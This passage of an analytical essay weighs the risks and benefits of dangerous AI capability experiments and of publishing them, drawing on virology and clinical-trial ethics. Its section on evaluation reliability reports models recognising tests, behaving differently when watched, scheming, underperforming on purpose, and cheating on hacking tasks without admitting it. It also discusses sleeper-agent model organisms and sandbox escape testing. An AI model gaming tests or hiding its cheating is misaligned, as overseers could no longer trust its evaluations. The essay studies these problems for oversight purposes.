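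### How good is the comparison with pathogens?

In online debates among AI safety researchers, critics of model organisms have pointed out that virologists used much the same arguments to defend gain-of-function experiments. One critic compared building misaligned models to testing atomic bombs to prepare for nuclear proliferation, and wanted alignment researchers to rely more on theory. Defenders answer that many of these experiments use models too weak to harm anyone, and that without such experiments, researchers would have to first test their safety methods on a dangerous model.

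The defenders are right that a model does not spread as a virus does. A virus can pass between people without anyone intending it, so a laboratory accident can start a pandemic by itself. Most accidents with model weights would also need a thief or a malicious user to cause harm. Stolen weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and running the largest models takes expensive hardware and expertise. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore think that the risk from malicious fine-tuning of frontier open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

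But people can make unlimited perfect copies of a model, and there is no vaccine against it. One person who modifies an open model can share the modified version with thousands of others. A model that could copy itself to new machines could spread without human help, so training a model to do this would be the nearest equivalent to making a virus transmissible.

The difference also matters less when the model's skill is in biology. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that evaluators should prioritize capabilities that could help someone create a transmissible agent, because harm from toxins and non-transmissible pathogens is self-limiting. A model that helped make a pandemic virus could cause unlimited spread without being infectious itself. Precautions for this kind of capability training should be at least as strict as those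 for the pathogen work the model would make easier.

Defenders also argue that dangerous AI will arrive whatever researchers do, whereas a virus made in a laboratory might never have evolved in nature. The evidence largely supports their claim about AI when it comes to capabilities. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. OpenAI considers it almost certain that AI with advanced hacking abilities will become available worldwide, although it builds such models and so has an interest in saying this.

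Even if that is true, it lowers the benefits of an experiment as well as its risks. Suppose a leaked model does *r* units of harm a month, and an equally dangerous model will be public in *L* months anyway. The leak then adds *rL* units of harm. If *r* is 2, to use an invented figure, the added harm is 20 when public models are ten months behind and 8 when they are four months behind. But a warning from the same experiment gives defenders a head start of at most *L* months, so it also becomes less valuable as *L* shrinks. A remedy, such as a better way to detect an attack, stays useful for longer. The argument from inevitability therefore justifies experiments that test remedies better than it justifies experiments that only show what is coming.

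It is also much weaker for dispositions. Developers can often avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early, which suggests that at least some harmful traits needn't arise. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* concedes that a trait produced on purpose might have different causes from one that arises by itself, so a remedy for the first might not work on the second. Hubinger and colleagues proposed producing each trait in several ways and gradually making the training more realistic. That makes the results more useful but also brings researchers closer to building what they are worried about.

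The most useful lesson from virology may be Gryphon's finding that the greatest danger comes from a combination of traits. A weak model with harmful aims can't do much, and a strong model that doesn't refuse requests mostly does what its users ask, but a strong model with harmful aims might act on them without any user. Researchers seldom need to combine strong capabilities with harmful aims, because they can study deception in a model that is poor at hacking and measure hacking in a model that hasn't been trained to deceive.

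Some questions may require a large model with a harmful disposition, since a few traits seem to appear only in large models. Schreiber and Goldstein limited the risk by using large models that were mostly already public and asking them to complete sentences, which gave the models no opportunity to attack anything. An experiment that requires a frontier model with a harmful disposition and working tools should meet a stricter standard. Before training the disposition, the researchers should instruct the unmodified model to break out of the planned sandbox, on a network with no outside connection, and proceed only if the model fails.

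## What happens when the benefits cannot be estimated?

Even a well-contained experiment leaves some risk, and a reviewer must then judge whether the knowledge is worth it. A dangerous-capability evaluation helps the bystanders who bear that risk only if four things happen:

1. The result is accurate.
2. It differs from what the developer expected.
3. Someone changes a decision because of it.
4. The new decision prevents harm that the old one would have allowed.

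This chain is a new construction, meant to make a test's social value easier to examine. Let *a*, *s* and *c* be the probabilities of the first three links, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, and let *h* be the harm that the new decision would prevent. The expected benefit is

B = *a* × *s* × *c* × *h*

Multiplying invented probabilities of 70%, 20% and 50% by 100 units of preventable harm gives an estimated benefit of 7 units. None of these four inputs looks unreasonable, but if each is three times too high, the estimate is 81 times too high.

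People easily overlook the third link. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that an evaluation is valuable only if it leads to a repair that would not have been made without it. At the firm it describes, findings arrived every two weeks for five months, but the firm changed its production software only three times. The firm may have lacked the capacity to fix more, but the pattern would be the same if it had bundled many fixes into a few releases.

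Results sometimes change decisions at AI companies. OpenAI's findings about Astra's hacking ability, for example, led it to keep many workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. But OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks because of the attack on Hugging Face, not a score. That pause may have done a lot of good. It would still be perverse for a reviewer to count the lessons of an accident among the expected benefits of the experiment that might cause it.

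### A test with no value

The chain leaves out one possibility, which is that an inaccurate result can change a decision for the worse. Decision theorists use a broader measure, the value of information, which is the expected gain from being able to decide after seeing a result instead of before. If L(*d*) is the loss that follows from decision *d*, and *r* is the result, the value is

V = min E[L(*d*)] − E[ min E[L(*d*) | *r*] ]

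where each minimum is over the available decisions. The first term is the expected loss from the best decision the developer could make without the test. The second is the average loss if the developer sees the result and then makes the best decision in light of it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model with standard safeguards does 100 units of harm. Strict safeguards prevent all that harm but block some legitimate users' work, a loss of 10 units whether or not the model is dangerous. Without a test, the expected loss is 20 units with standard safeguards and 10 with strict ones, so the developer should choose the strict ones.

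Now add an evaluation that raises an alarm for 70% of dangerous models and, wrongly, for 10% of safe ones.

1. The model triggers an alarm in 22% of cases. The developer uses strict safeguards, which contributes 0.22 × 10 = 2.2 to the expected loss.
2. The model passes in the other 78%. A pass lowers the chance of danger to about 7.7%, so standard safeguards now have an expected loss of 7.7, which is better than 10. This contributes 0.78 × 7.7 = 6.
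3. The total is 8.2, compared with 10 without the test, so the test is worth 1.8.

If the evaluation catches only half of dangerous models, a model that passes still has about a 12% chance of being dangerous. Standard safeguards would then have an expected loss of 12, so the developer should keep the strict ones whether or not the evaluation flags the model. Because no result would change that decision, the evaluation has zero value, and nothing can justify the risk of running it. In this example, the evaluation has value only if it catches more than 60% of dangerous models.

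The better test is awkward too, because bystanders bear both the risk of the test and the risk of its mistakes. Under strict safeguards the model does no harm to outsiders, but once the developer relies on a pass, the expected harm from dangerous models that the test misses is 6. Legitimate users gain more than 6 from facing fewer restrictions, so the test still has positive social value.

### Where the verdict flips

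The chance that the model is dangerous is usually the least certain input. The table keeps the 70% test and varies that chance.

| Chance the model is dangerous | Best safeguards without the test | After a pass | After an alarm | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Standard | Standard | Standard | 0 |
| 1% | Standard | Standard | Standard | 0 |
| 5% | Standard | Standard | Strict | 2.2 |
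| 10% | Either | Standard | Strict | 5.4 |
| 20% | Strict | Standard | Strict | 1.8 |
| 50% | Strict | Strict | Strict | 0 |

The test has value only if the chance of danger is between about 1.6% and 25%. Higher stakes don't necessarily make the test more valuable. If the chance is 5% but a dangerous release would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the developer should use strict safeguards whatever the result, so the test has no value.

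A reviewer also has to subtract the harm the test might do. If an escape during the test would cause 100 units of harm, a 5% chance that the model is dangerous justifies the test only when the chance of escape is below 2.2%.

A reviewer can reach a decision even when the estimates span wide ranges. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of danger between 5% and 20%, and the chance of an escape between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The risk of the test is then at most 1 and its value at least 1.8, so the test is justified across both ranges. But if the chance of danger could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the value might be zero, and further work on the sandbox would not settle whether the test is justified.

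Having no defensible probability at all is a different problem. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for pandemic deaths was enormous, but it started from records of laboratory infections, which a critic could dispute. Nobody has comparable records for estimating the chance that a model far more capable than its predecessors will escape from a new kind of sandbox. One reviewer might put it at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 100,000. Averaging doesn't help, because the ordinary average is 5%, which is above the 2.2% limit, while the geometric average is 0.1%, which is below it. The verdict would therefore depend on the choice of average.

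### How medicine gets its estimates

Drug developers start with little idea of whether a drug will work, so they test it in stages. After laboratory and animal studies, a phase 1 trial tests safety and dosage in a small group, phase 2 tests for signs of benefit, and phase 3 compares the drug with standard treatment in many more people. Researchers use the results of each stage to decide whether to expose more people in the next. *Designing Preclinical Studies in Germline Gene Editing* quotes the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman, who argued that a trial should never exceed "a modest translational distance" from the experiments that came before it.

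The early evidence is often poor. Kimmelman and London (2011), in *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials*, cite an analysis in which only 12% of animal studies had assigned treatments at random and 14% had assessed outcomes blind. Only about 5% of cancer products that enter trials eventually win a licence. Part of the problem, they argue, is that decision-makers look only at studies of the drug in front of them. When Eli Lilly tested semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug meant to reduce the protein amyloid, eight other anti-amyloid drugs had already failed or been abandoned. Patients who took semagacestat did worse than those on placebo. (Regulators have since approved anti-amyloid antibodies, so a bad record for a class of drugs is a reason for doubt and no more than that.)

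*Assessing risk/benefit for trials using preclinical evidence* (Kimmelman and Henderson, 2016) turned this advice into a two-step method. Evaluators first gather all the relevant preclinical studies and judge how promising the drug is, allowing for flaws that could make the results misleading. They then adjust that judgement according to how similar drugs with similar evidence have fared in people. *Ten Questions for Ethics Committees Evaluating the Strength of Evidence* describes a later framework, which breaks the case for a trial into a series of mechanistic steps so that a committee can examine each one. The benefit chain breaks down the case for an evaluation in much the same way.

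These methods need information that committees often don't get. *Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures* (Wieschowski, Chin and colleagues, 2018) examined the documents for 109 early trials at three German review boards. The documents reported 708 preclinical studies of whether a treatment worked, and fewer than 5% of these described the basic precautions against misleading results. In *How Can Institutional Review Boards Best Interpret Preclinical Data?*, Lavery (2011) thought that inferring human risks from animal data takes "a leap of faith" however good the data are.

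Medicine deals with weak early evidence partly by no longer claiming that the first patients will benefit. *Extending Clinical Equipoise to Phase 1 Trials Involving Patients* (Anderson and Kimmelman, 2010) concluded provisionally that therapeutic grounds can't generally justify the risks of giving patients a drug in a first-in-human trial. The justification has to come from social value, and the paper said that a framework for weighing the risks against that value still needed to be developed. A phase 1 committee is therefore in much the same position as a reviewer of an AI evaluation, except that the trial's participants consented and any harm is usually limited to them.

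By phase 3 the estimates are much better. According to Kimmelman and London, several analyses of randomised cancer trials found that new treatments were about as likely to prove better than the comparison treatment as to prove worse. That record gives clinical equipoise a factual basis, because doctors can cite decades of trials as evidence that the profession doesn't know in advance which treatment is better.

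### What AI research lacks

AI developers have something like preclinical evidence, since they can test small models before large ones and use simulated networks before real ones. They could also run experiments in phases fairly easily. Replication is harder, because outsiders usually can't repeat a test on an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, and the developer may move on to another model before anyone can publish a second result.

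The most serious gap is in the record of outcomes. To apply the second step of Kimmelman and Henderson's method, a reviewer needs to know how often similar evaluations have surprised the developer, changed a decision or caused an accident. Companies publish many scores and, since July 2026, some detailed accounts of accidents, but no developer appears to publish a log that connects its results to its decisions.

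Without such a log, experts have no shared priors (agreed starting probabilities), and their disagreement can't justify an experiment the way equipoise justifies a clinical trial. In a cancer trial, near-even odds mean a patient gives up little by enrolling. But experts could be evenly split over an AI test whose failure would do far more harm than its success would prevent, so an even split should not reassure bystanders.

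### How informative are AI evaluations?

The first link in the chain, the accuracy of a result, has become harder to assume because models are getting better at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read 746 transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

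Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. Some evidence suggests that they do at least recognise tests unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of a model's internal activity, which found signs that the model had recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

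The effect on behaviour is less clear, and even its direction varies:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post that calls its results tentative, added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, the rate barely changed.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved *worse* in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its performance, and giving it a false purpose made its performance worse.
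- Earlier work that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises found that adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

These experiments used different models and tasks, so their results may all be right. But a reviewer can't correct a model's score without knowing the size and direction of the error for that model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, its own scoring linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice the model made, yet Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

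Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

ED = P(test) − P(deployment)

where each P is the rate of some behaviour. If a model schemes in 5% of tests and the differential is −20 percentage points, it schemes in 25% of real use, well over a safety limit of 10% that it seemed to meet. They prove that no average score, however many runs it combines, can reveal the differential, because two models with the same average can have completely different ones.

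Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, but a dangerous-capability evaluation is supposed to measure what they *can* do. The main worries in such an evaluation are that a model will underperform on purpose or cheat to get a high score. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it.

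An alarm is still easier to trust than a pass. Once evaluators have checked that a model didn't cheat, a successful attack proves that it can carry one out, whatever it believed about the situation, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't draw out its full ability. In the table above, an alarm can change the choice of safeguards if the developer would otherwise use standard ones, and a pass can change it if the developer would otherwise use strict ones. Dangerous evaluations are therefore most informative for developers inclined to release with few precautions. They are less informative for cautious developers, who need a trustworthy pass, because current tests are worst at providing one.

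### The proportionality test

European regulators face a similar question, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and EU law requires such demands to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, drew on workshops that the European Commission's AI Office had organised. They proposed asking three things about an evaluation:

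- **Is it suitable?** It must provide enough information about the risk. They judge this by how realistic it is, whether it can detect meaningful changes in performance, how closely it relates to the risk, and how rigorous its measurements are.
- **Is it necessary?** No other evaluation should be at least as informative and less burdensome.
- **Is it balanced?** The burden must not clearly outweigh the information.

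They recommend starting with cheap, simple tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the first results are worrying or inconclusive. Their example uses three hacking evaluations. HonestCyberEval shows a model the section of code that contains a planted flaw, so a model that fails even with this help probably poses little risk. BountyBench is closer to how human experts work, and CyberGym covers the most flaws but appears to cost the most to run.

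Mougan and colleagues use "burden" to mean cost and intrusion for the developer, but a reviewer could substitute risk to bystanders and keep the rest of the method. A developer would then run the most dangerous version of a test only after safer versions had failed to settle the question. This ordering resembles the phases of a drug trial and is probably the most useful part of the proposal for dangerous capability experiments.

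The substitution creates two difficulties. First, more realistic tests are often more dangerous, as the UK institute found when it connected its models to the internet, so suitability and safety can conflict. Second, a model's early failure is reassuring only if the model was trying and the evaluators drew out its full ability. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that weighing information against burden remains an open challenge and ultimately takes a normative judgement. A reviewer can use their test to decide which evaluations to compare, but not how much information is enough.

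### What a reviewer can do without an estimate

One response is to weigh benefits against harms explicitly anyway. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) scores an evaluation by its expected information gain minus its expected ethical harm and its cost, with a weight for each kind of harm. One of its examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft tested in user studies before trying it live on Twitter in 2016. Users exploited a previously unknown weakness to make it produce offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Scoring harm separately makes a team acknowledge that testing can hurt people, and the weights show where its members disagree.

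Gupta and colleagues recognise that information matters only through its effect on what a team does, so they suggest replacing information gain with the improvement over taking no action. This measure can greatly overstate a test's value. In the example with a 20% chance of danger, taking no action means releasing the model with standard safeguards, at an expected loss of 20. The test reduces the expected loss to 8.2, apparently a gain of 11.8. But the developer could have reduced it to 10 by adopting strict safeguards without any test, so the test's true value is 1.8. The test has to be compared with the best decision available without it. Even with that correction, a team still needs a source for its estimates. Gupta and colleagues call this the "cold start" problem and suggest looking at similar models, which helps only if someone has kept records.

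A reviewer who can't estimate the benefit can instead set a maximum expected harm and reject any experiment that exceeds it, whatever its potential benefit, just as Weijer's rule limits nontherapeutic risk for patients who can't consent. A developer can't get around this cap with an optimistic account of what it might learn. But a cap alone would allow any number of pointless experiments just below it and block a few valuable ones above it. It also depends on an estimate of the risk, which may be no more defensible than an estimate of the benefit. A rule about physical conditions, such as no route to the internet, is easier to check than a probability.

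When reviewers can't estimate a project's benefit, they can sometimes set an upper limit on it. In *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research*, Greene and Casagrande (2022) assume that the project succeeds completely, so its benefit can't exceed the harm the disease would otherwise do. Reviewers answer up to six yes-or-no questions, such as whether any variant of the pathogen is circulating in people or domestic animals, and whether the variants under study are likely to evolve naturally. The answers place the project on a five-point scale from "more certain" to "extremely uncertain" benefits. Reviewers don't have to predict the results or be experts in the field.

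In an AI version, reviewers might ask whether models in public use already have the capability, whether one is likely to have it soon, and whether the test would help someone build a defence. They can also use value of information to set an upper limit on a test's benefit. With a 20% chance of danger, a perfect test would reduce the expected loss from 10 to 2, so no test can be worth more than 8. A reviewer can therefore reject an evaluation with an expected harm of 9 without knowing how accurate it is.

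A ceiling on an experiment's benefits can rule the experiment out, but it can't show that the experiment is worthwhile. It is least useful when the stakes are highest, because if a test might in principle help prevent a catastrophe, a ceiling like Greene and Casagrande's is so high that almost any risk falls below it, even though the test may contribute almost nothing. They state that their score covers only one part of a decision and that reviewers must assess risk and scientific merit separately.

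Precaution is hard to apply because it can count for or against a test. Mougan and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle in EU law favours continuing to evaluate a model until there is adequate confidence about its risk. Someone more worried about the evaluation itself could cite the same principle to stop it. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in ineffective measures by acting too early or leave society vulnerable by waiting for proof.

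The dilemma is less severe for a single developer, which can be cautious about both the model and the test. It can treat the model as dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and run only tests that would be safe even if the model is dangerous. This doesn't require estimating a probability, but somebody still has to decide what evidence would be enough to relax the safeguards.

The remaining remedy is to commit in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that an evaluation report, or a plan registered beforehand, explain which decisions the results will inform and which outcomes would trigger specific actions. This repairs the third link of the chain. It also lets a reviewer reject a test as having no value, without any arithmetic, if the developer lists the same action for every possible result. But a commitment doesn't make the result more accurate, and the action it triggers may not prevent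 much harm. Companies can also revise their commitments, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026.

Developers could make these commitments more useful by recording next to each one, before the test, how likely they think each result is. Afterwards, they would record what happened and what they did. After a hundred evaluations, reviewers would know how often a given kind of test produces unexpected results and how often it changes a decision. This would be the start of a record similar to the one that makes equipoise credible in medicine. It would take time to build, and it would be less informative about new models as they became less like the old ones.

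Until such records exist, a reviewer who cannot defensibly estimate the benefit should refuse any experiment that poses more than minimal risk to bystanders, unless the developer can name a decision that depends on the result and show that safer tests have failed to settle it. This rule would be hardest on exploratory research. Hubinger and colleagues could not have listed every decision that *Sleeper Agents* might affect, and requiring such a list for harmless experiments would stop a lot of good science. But exploratory researchers can usually work with weaker models and sealed environments, where the risk is low enough that reviewers don't need to estimate the benefit.

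## What should be published, and in what detail?

Publishing an experiment can be dangerous even if running it was harmless. Researchers who study a weak model in a sealed environment put almost nobody at risk, but a reader could use their method on a stronger model that has no safeguards. Clinical methods help less with this risk than with the others, because American regulators told IRBs to disregard most of it when assessing research risks.

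### What IRBs must ignore

Under the Common Rule, which gives effects on public policy as an example, an IRB should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it reviews. SACHRP called the clause a useful boundary and illustrated it with a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with criminal records. A board should consider whether the results would stigmatise those families, but not whether officials might later use the results to justify watching them more closely, because that harm is speculative and depends on other people's decisions.

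The clause excludes misuse of a dangerous-capability result, as it does the surveillance, because the misuse happens only if a stranger reads the paper, decides to do harm and succeeds. A board that followed the clause could examine an uplift study's consent forms and laboratory safety in detail without asking whether the published prompts would help someone build a weapon, which may be the largest risk the study creates.

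The case for keeping the clause is that it stops boards from blocking research because they dislike where it might lead. Elisa Hurley of PRIM&R, an American association for research-ethics professionals, suggested on its blog that AI research might be a reason to revisit the clause. A reader who had always disliked the clause replied that one meeting had made it clear that some IRB staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. Another reason to keep the clause is that board members have no special skill at predicting what criminals will do with a paper.

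Hurley's examples were biased algorithms and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. She pointed to a Stanford University programme that makes AI researchers address the possible harms of their work to society as a condition of funding. The same reader argued more generally that boards already consider "the importance of the knowledge", which can be negative. A board that counts the possible benefits of other people using a result, but not the possible harms, will approve studies too readily. This bias is severe for dangerous-capability research, because nearly all the benefit and much of the harm come from other people applying what they have read.

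The phrase "long-range" also fits some of these harms badly, because someone can misuse a model's weights on the day they are released. A sensible compromise would keep the clause for effects that work through persuasion, such as changes in opinion or law, and drop it where a reader could use the published material as a tool. The regulations don't draw this distinction, but the clause seldom binds AI developers, so they could adopt the distinction today.

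### Taking a paper apart

Component analysis was designed for procedures, but a reviewer can also apply it to a publication, which usually contains several parts that researchers could release separately. Suppose a developer finds that cheap extra training makes an open model much better at planning dangerous experiments. The table divides the resulting paper into five components. The division and most of the entries are new, but Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, made the underlying point that insights, code and weights help different people.

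| Component | Who benefits | Who could misuse it | Can the developer withhold it separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline finding | Governments, other developers, the public | People who had not known it was possible | Yes, but then outsiders cannot respond to the danger |
| Method | Scientists who want to check or extend the work | Skilled groups that could follow it but not invent it | Partly, since even an outline guides an expert |
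| Prompts and data | Evaluators who want to repeat the test | Less skilled users, and anyone training a model for the task | Yes, and vetted researchers can still have them |
| Code | Evaluators, who save time | People who could not write it themselves | Yes, though experts can rewrite it from a full method |
| Weights | Researchers who cannot afford the training | Anyone with the hardware to run them | Yes, but nobody can recall them after release |

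Each component of a publication needs its own justification. A government that wants to know whether open models have become more dangerous needs the main finding, some account of how the developer measured it, and perhaps the scores before and after training. It does not need the training data, so the value of warning the government cannot justify releasing that data.

Data can be the most hazardous part of a paper that looks defensive. WMDP was meant to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models, but an attacker could train a model on its questions. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on them for a legitimate purpose.

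The components also interact, as they did in OpenAI's July evaluation. If a full method lets an expert rewrite the code in a week, withholding only the code protects against novices but delays experts by only a week. A reviewer should therefore group the components that would let the same person do the same harm, and ask what readers would lose if the whole group were withheld.

### When defenders gain more than attackers

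Publication can reduce misuse as well as increase it, because it warns potential victims and helps them prepare. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the balance depends partly on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A paper most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but not discover it. The balance also depends on whether defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

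A small calculation shows how these factors combine, although the notation is not theirs. Let *H* be the harm attackers would do without the publication and *A* the extra harm it enables. Let *f* be the chance that it leads to a working defence and *g* the share of targets that adopt the defence. If nobody would have found the defence otherwise, the expected harm after publication is

(*H* + *A*)(1 − *fg*)

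which is less than *H* only if *fg* is greater than *A* ÷ (*H* + *A*).

If *H* is 100 and *A* is 20, in invented units, *fg* must exceed about 17% for publication to reduce the harm. A software flaw might have a 90% chance of a fix that reaches 80% of users, in which case publication cuts the harm from 100 to about 34. For a new way to make a pathogen, the chance of a fix might be 20% and its reach 50%, and publication raises the harm to 108. If attackers would never have found the knowledge themselves, *H* is zero, and publication can't reduce the harm however good the defence is.

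The formula also shows why it can help to tell defenders first. If they can build and distribute the same defence in private, the harm in the software example falls to 28, because attackers never get the extra 20. But fewer people will look for a solution, so *f* may be lower.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security, where patches take little effort and are often installed automatically. Much AI misuse instead exploits social habits. For example, criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would harm security more than help it. They did not consider the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publishing.

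Their conclusion needs some adjustment for models that break into computers. The older norm works well when an evaluation finds a particular software flaw. The developer should report the flaw and publish once there is a patch. A technique that makes any model better at finding flaws is different, because no single patch protects against it.

They also wanted researchers to disregard the argument that somebody else will publish soon, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good way to handle a race between laboratories. But they went too far in applying it to knowledge that is already in the literature, for which marginal risk is the right measure.

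### Withholding in practice

In December 2011, the US biosecurity board reviewed the H5N1 papers by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams. It recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It proposed sharing those details privately with health officials and scientists who had a good reason to see them.

Nobody had a system for sharing the details only with approved recipients. Governments would have had to decide who qualified, in which countries, and how to stop recipients from passing the details on. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu researchers, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board then reviewed revised manuscripts, which made clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. It voted unanimously to support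 publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's, and both appeared in full by June. The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad.

Some of the benefit that defenders later claimed came from the disputed details, since a redacted paper would not have named the mutations that prompted American health officials to send teams to Cambodia. The board may still have been right in December, because officials could have received the list privately. But publishing only the finding depends on having a working way to share the rest with the people who need it.

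GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by current standards, was an early test of withholding weights. In February 2019 OpenAI described the model and released a small version, but held back the larger ones because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages until November, when it published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

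Two master's students at Brown University had by then built and published their own version of the model, using roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They wanted to show that withholding the weights was futile because a malicious group could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe replied to arguments of this kind that less capable attackers matter too, since many fraudsters can't retrain a model even if a state can. The students' project still showed that the protection from withholding weights depends on how hard the published method is to follow, and once they had released their copy, fraudsters no longer needed to retrain anything.

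The debate about GPT-2 was public but not rigorous. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI for delaying release, arguing that such models were not dangerous. He later justified releasing his own team's model immediately by arguing that the dangers were a reason for openness. Either argument can be right in a particular case, but someone who accepts both has no reason to withhold any model, whether or not it is dangerous.

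In the most successful attempt, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues studied the software that companies making DNA to order use to screen for dangerous sequences. They reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software did not reliably detect. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Before publishing, they told the screening companies and helped them write patches. The patched software caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work.

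The paper describes the weakness and the repair but leaves out the most hazardous data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, keeps this material in tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want access must explain who they are and what they plan to do, and those the non-profit approves sign an agreement about use. Microsoft, where Wittmann and Horvitz work, provided money to keep the system running.

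These researchers had advantages that the flu scientists lacked. A fix existed, a small number of companies could install it, and the private channel was in place before the paper came out. But some DNA suppliers don't screen their orders, and no patch to screening software can stop them from filling a dangerous one. Researchers who publish on dangerous AI capabilities could copy the tiers for prompts and data quite easily, but they will seldom have such a convenient patch.

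### RAND's forms

Most researchers decide what to withhold when the paper is nearly finished, by which time they have every reason to want it out. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, moves the first decision to the start of the project. It works as follows:

1. With the proposal, researchers complete a short form on whether the work might generate hazardous information, who could exploit it, how severe the harm could be, and what benefits would be lost by not sharing it.
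2. Within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the midpoint, they answer 16 more detailed questions. They score the likelihood of misuse from 1 to 5, and answer questions about consequences, such as whether anyone could prevent or detect the misuse.
3. Averaged and adjusted scores place the project on a five-by-five grid, which suggests anything from unrestricted publication to stopping the work.
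4. They repeat both forms at the end, before publication, to catch hazards that nobody expected.

A hypothetical study with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 counts as intermediate risk. The recommendation is to continue the research and publish its results without the methodology or sensitive datasets. This resembles component analysis, but the grid gives the whole project one score, and the method and data are separated only when deciding what to withhold. Scoring them separately would be better, since one may be harmless and the other harmful.

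The two forms take about an hour and a half to complete, so a developer that runs many evaluations could use them. But the scale works poorly for catastrophes. Its lowest likelihood score covers everything up to "very unlikely", which means as much as 20% in the US intelligence standard on which the scale is based. A 0.01% chance and a 1% chance of ten million deaths would get the same score, although the expected tolls are 1,000 and 100,000. The framework notes this weakness and recommends calculating expected values directly for unlikely but grave events. Reviewers of dangerous AI research would have to do that most of the time, with unreliable inputs.

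RAND's process also depends heavily on the lead researcher recognising a hazard, because the first form ends if they answer "no" to its opening question. The centre's leaders check the answer and can call in outside experts, but they make the final decision themselves.

### What Anthropic redacted

Companies also withhold evidence for reasons other than concern about misuse. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this confidential information could accelerate other AI developers.

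*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR had seen training metrics, computing budgets and scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This second conclusion matters at least as much for predicting what comes next, but readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

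The loss was greater because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. If the evidence had been clear, readers would have lost little by relying on METR's judgement. Instead, they have one group's judgement on a question where other experts might reasonably have disagreed.

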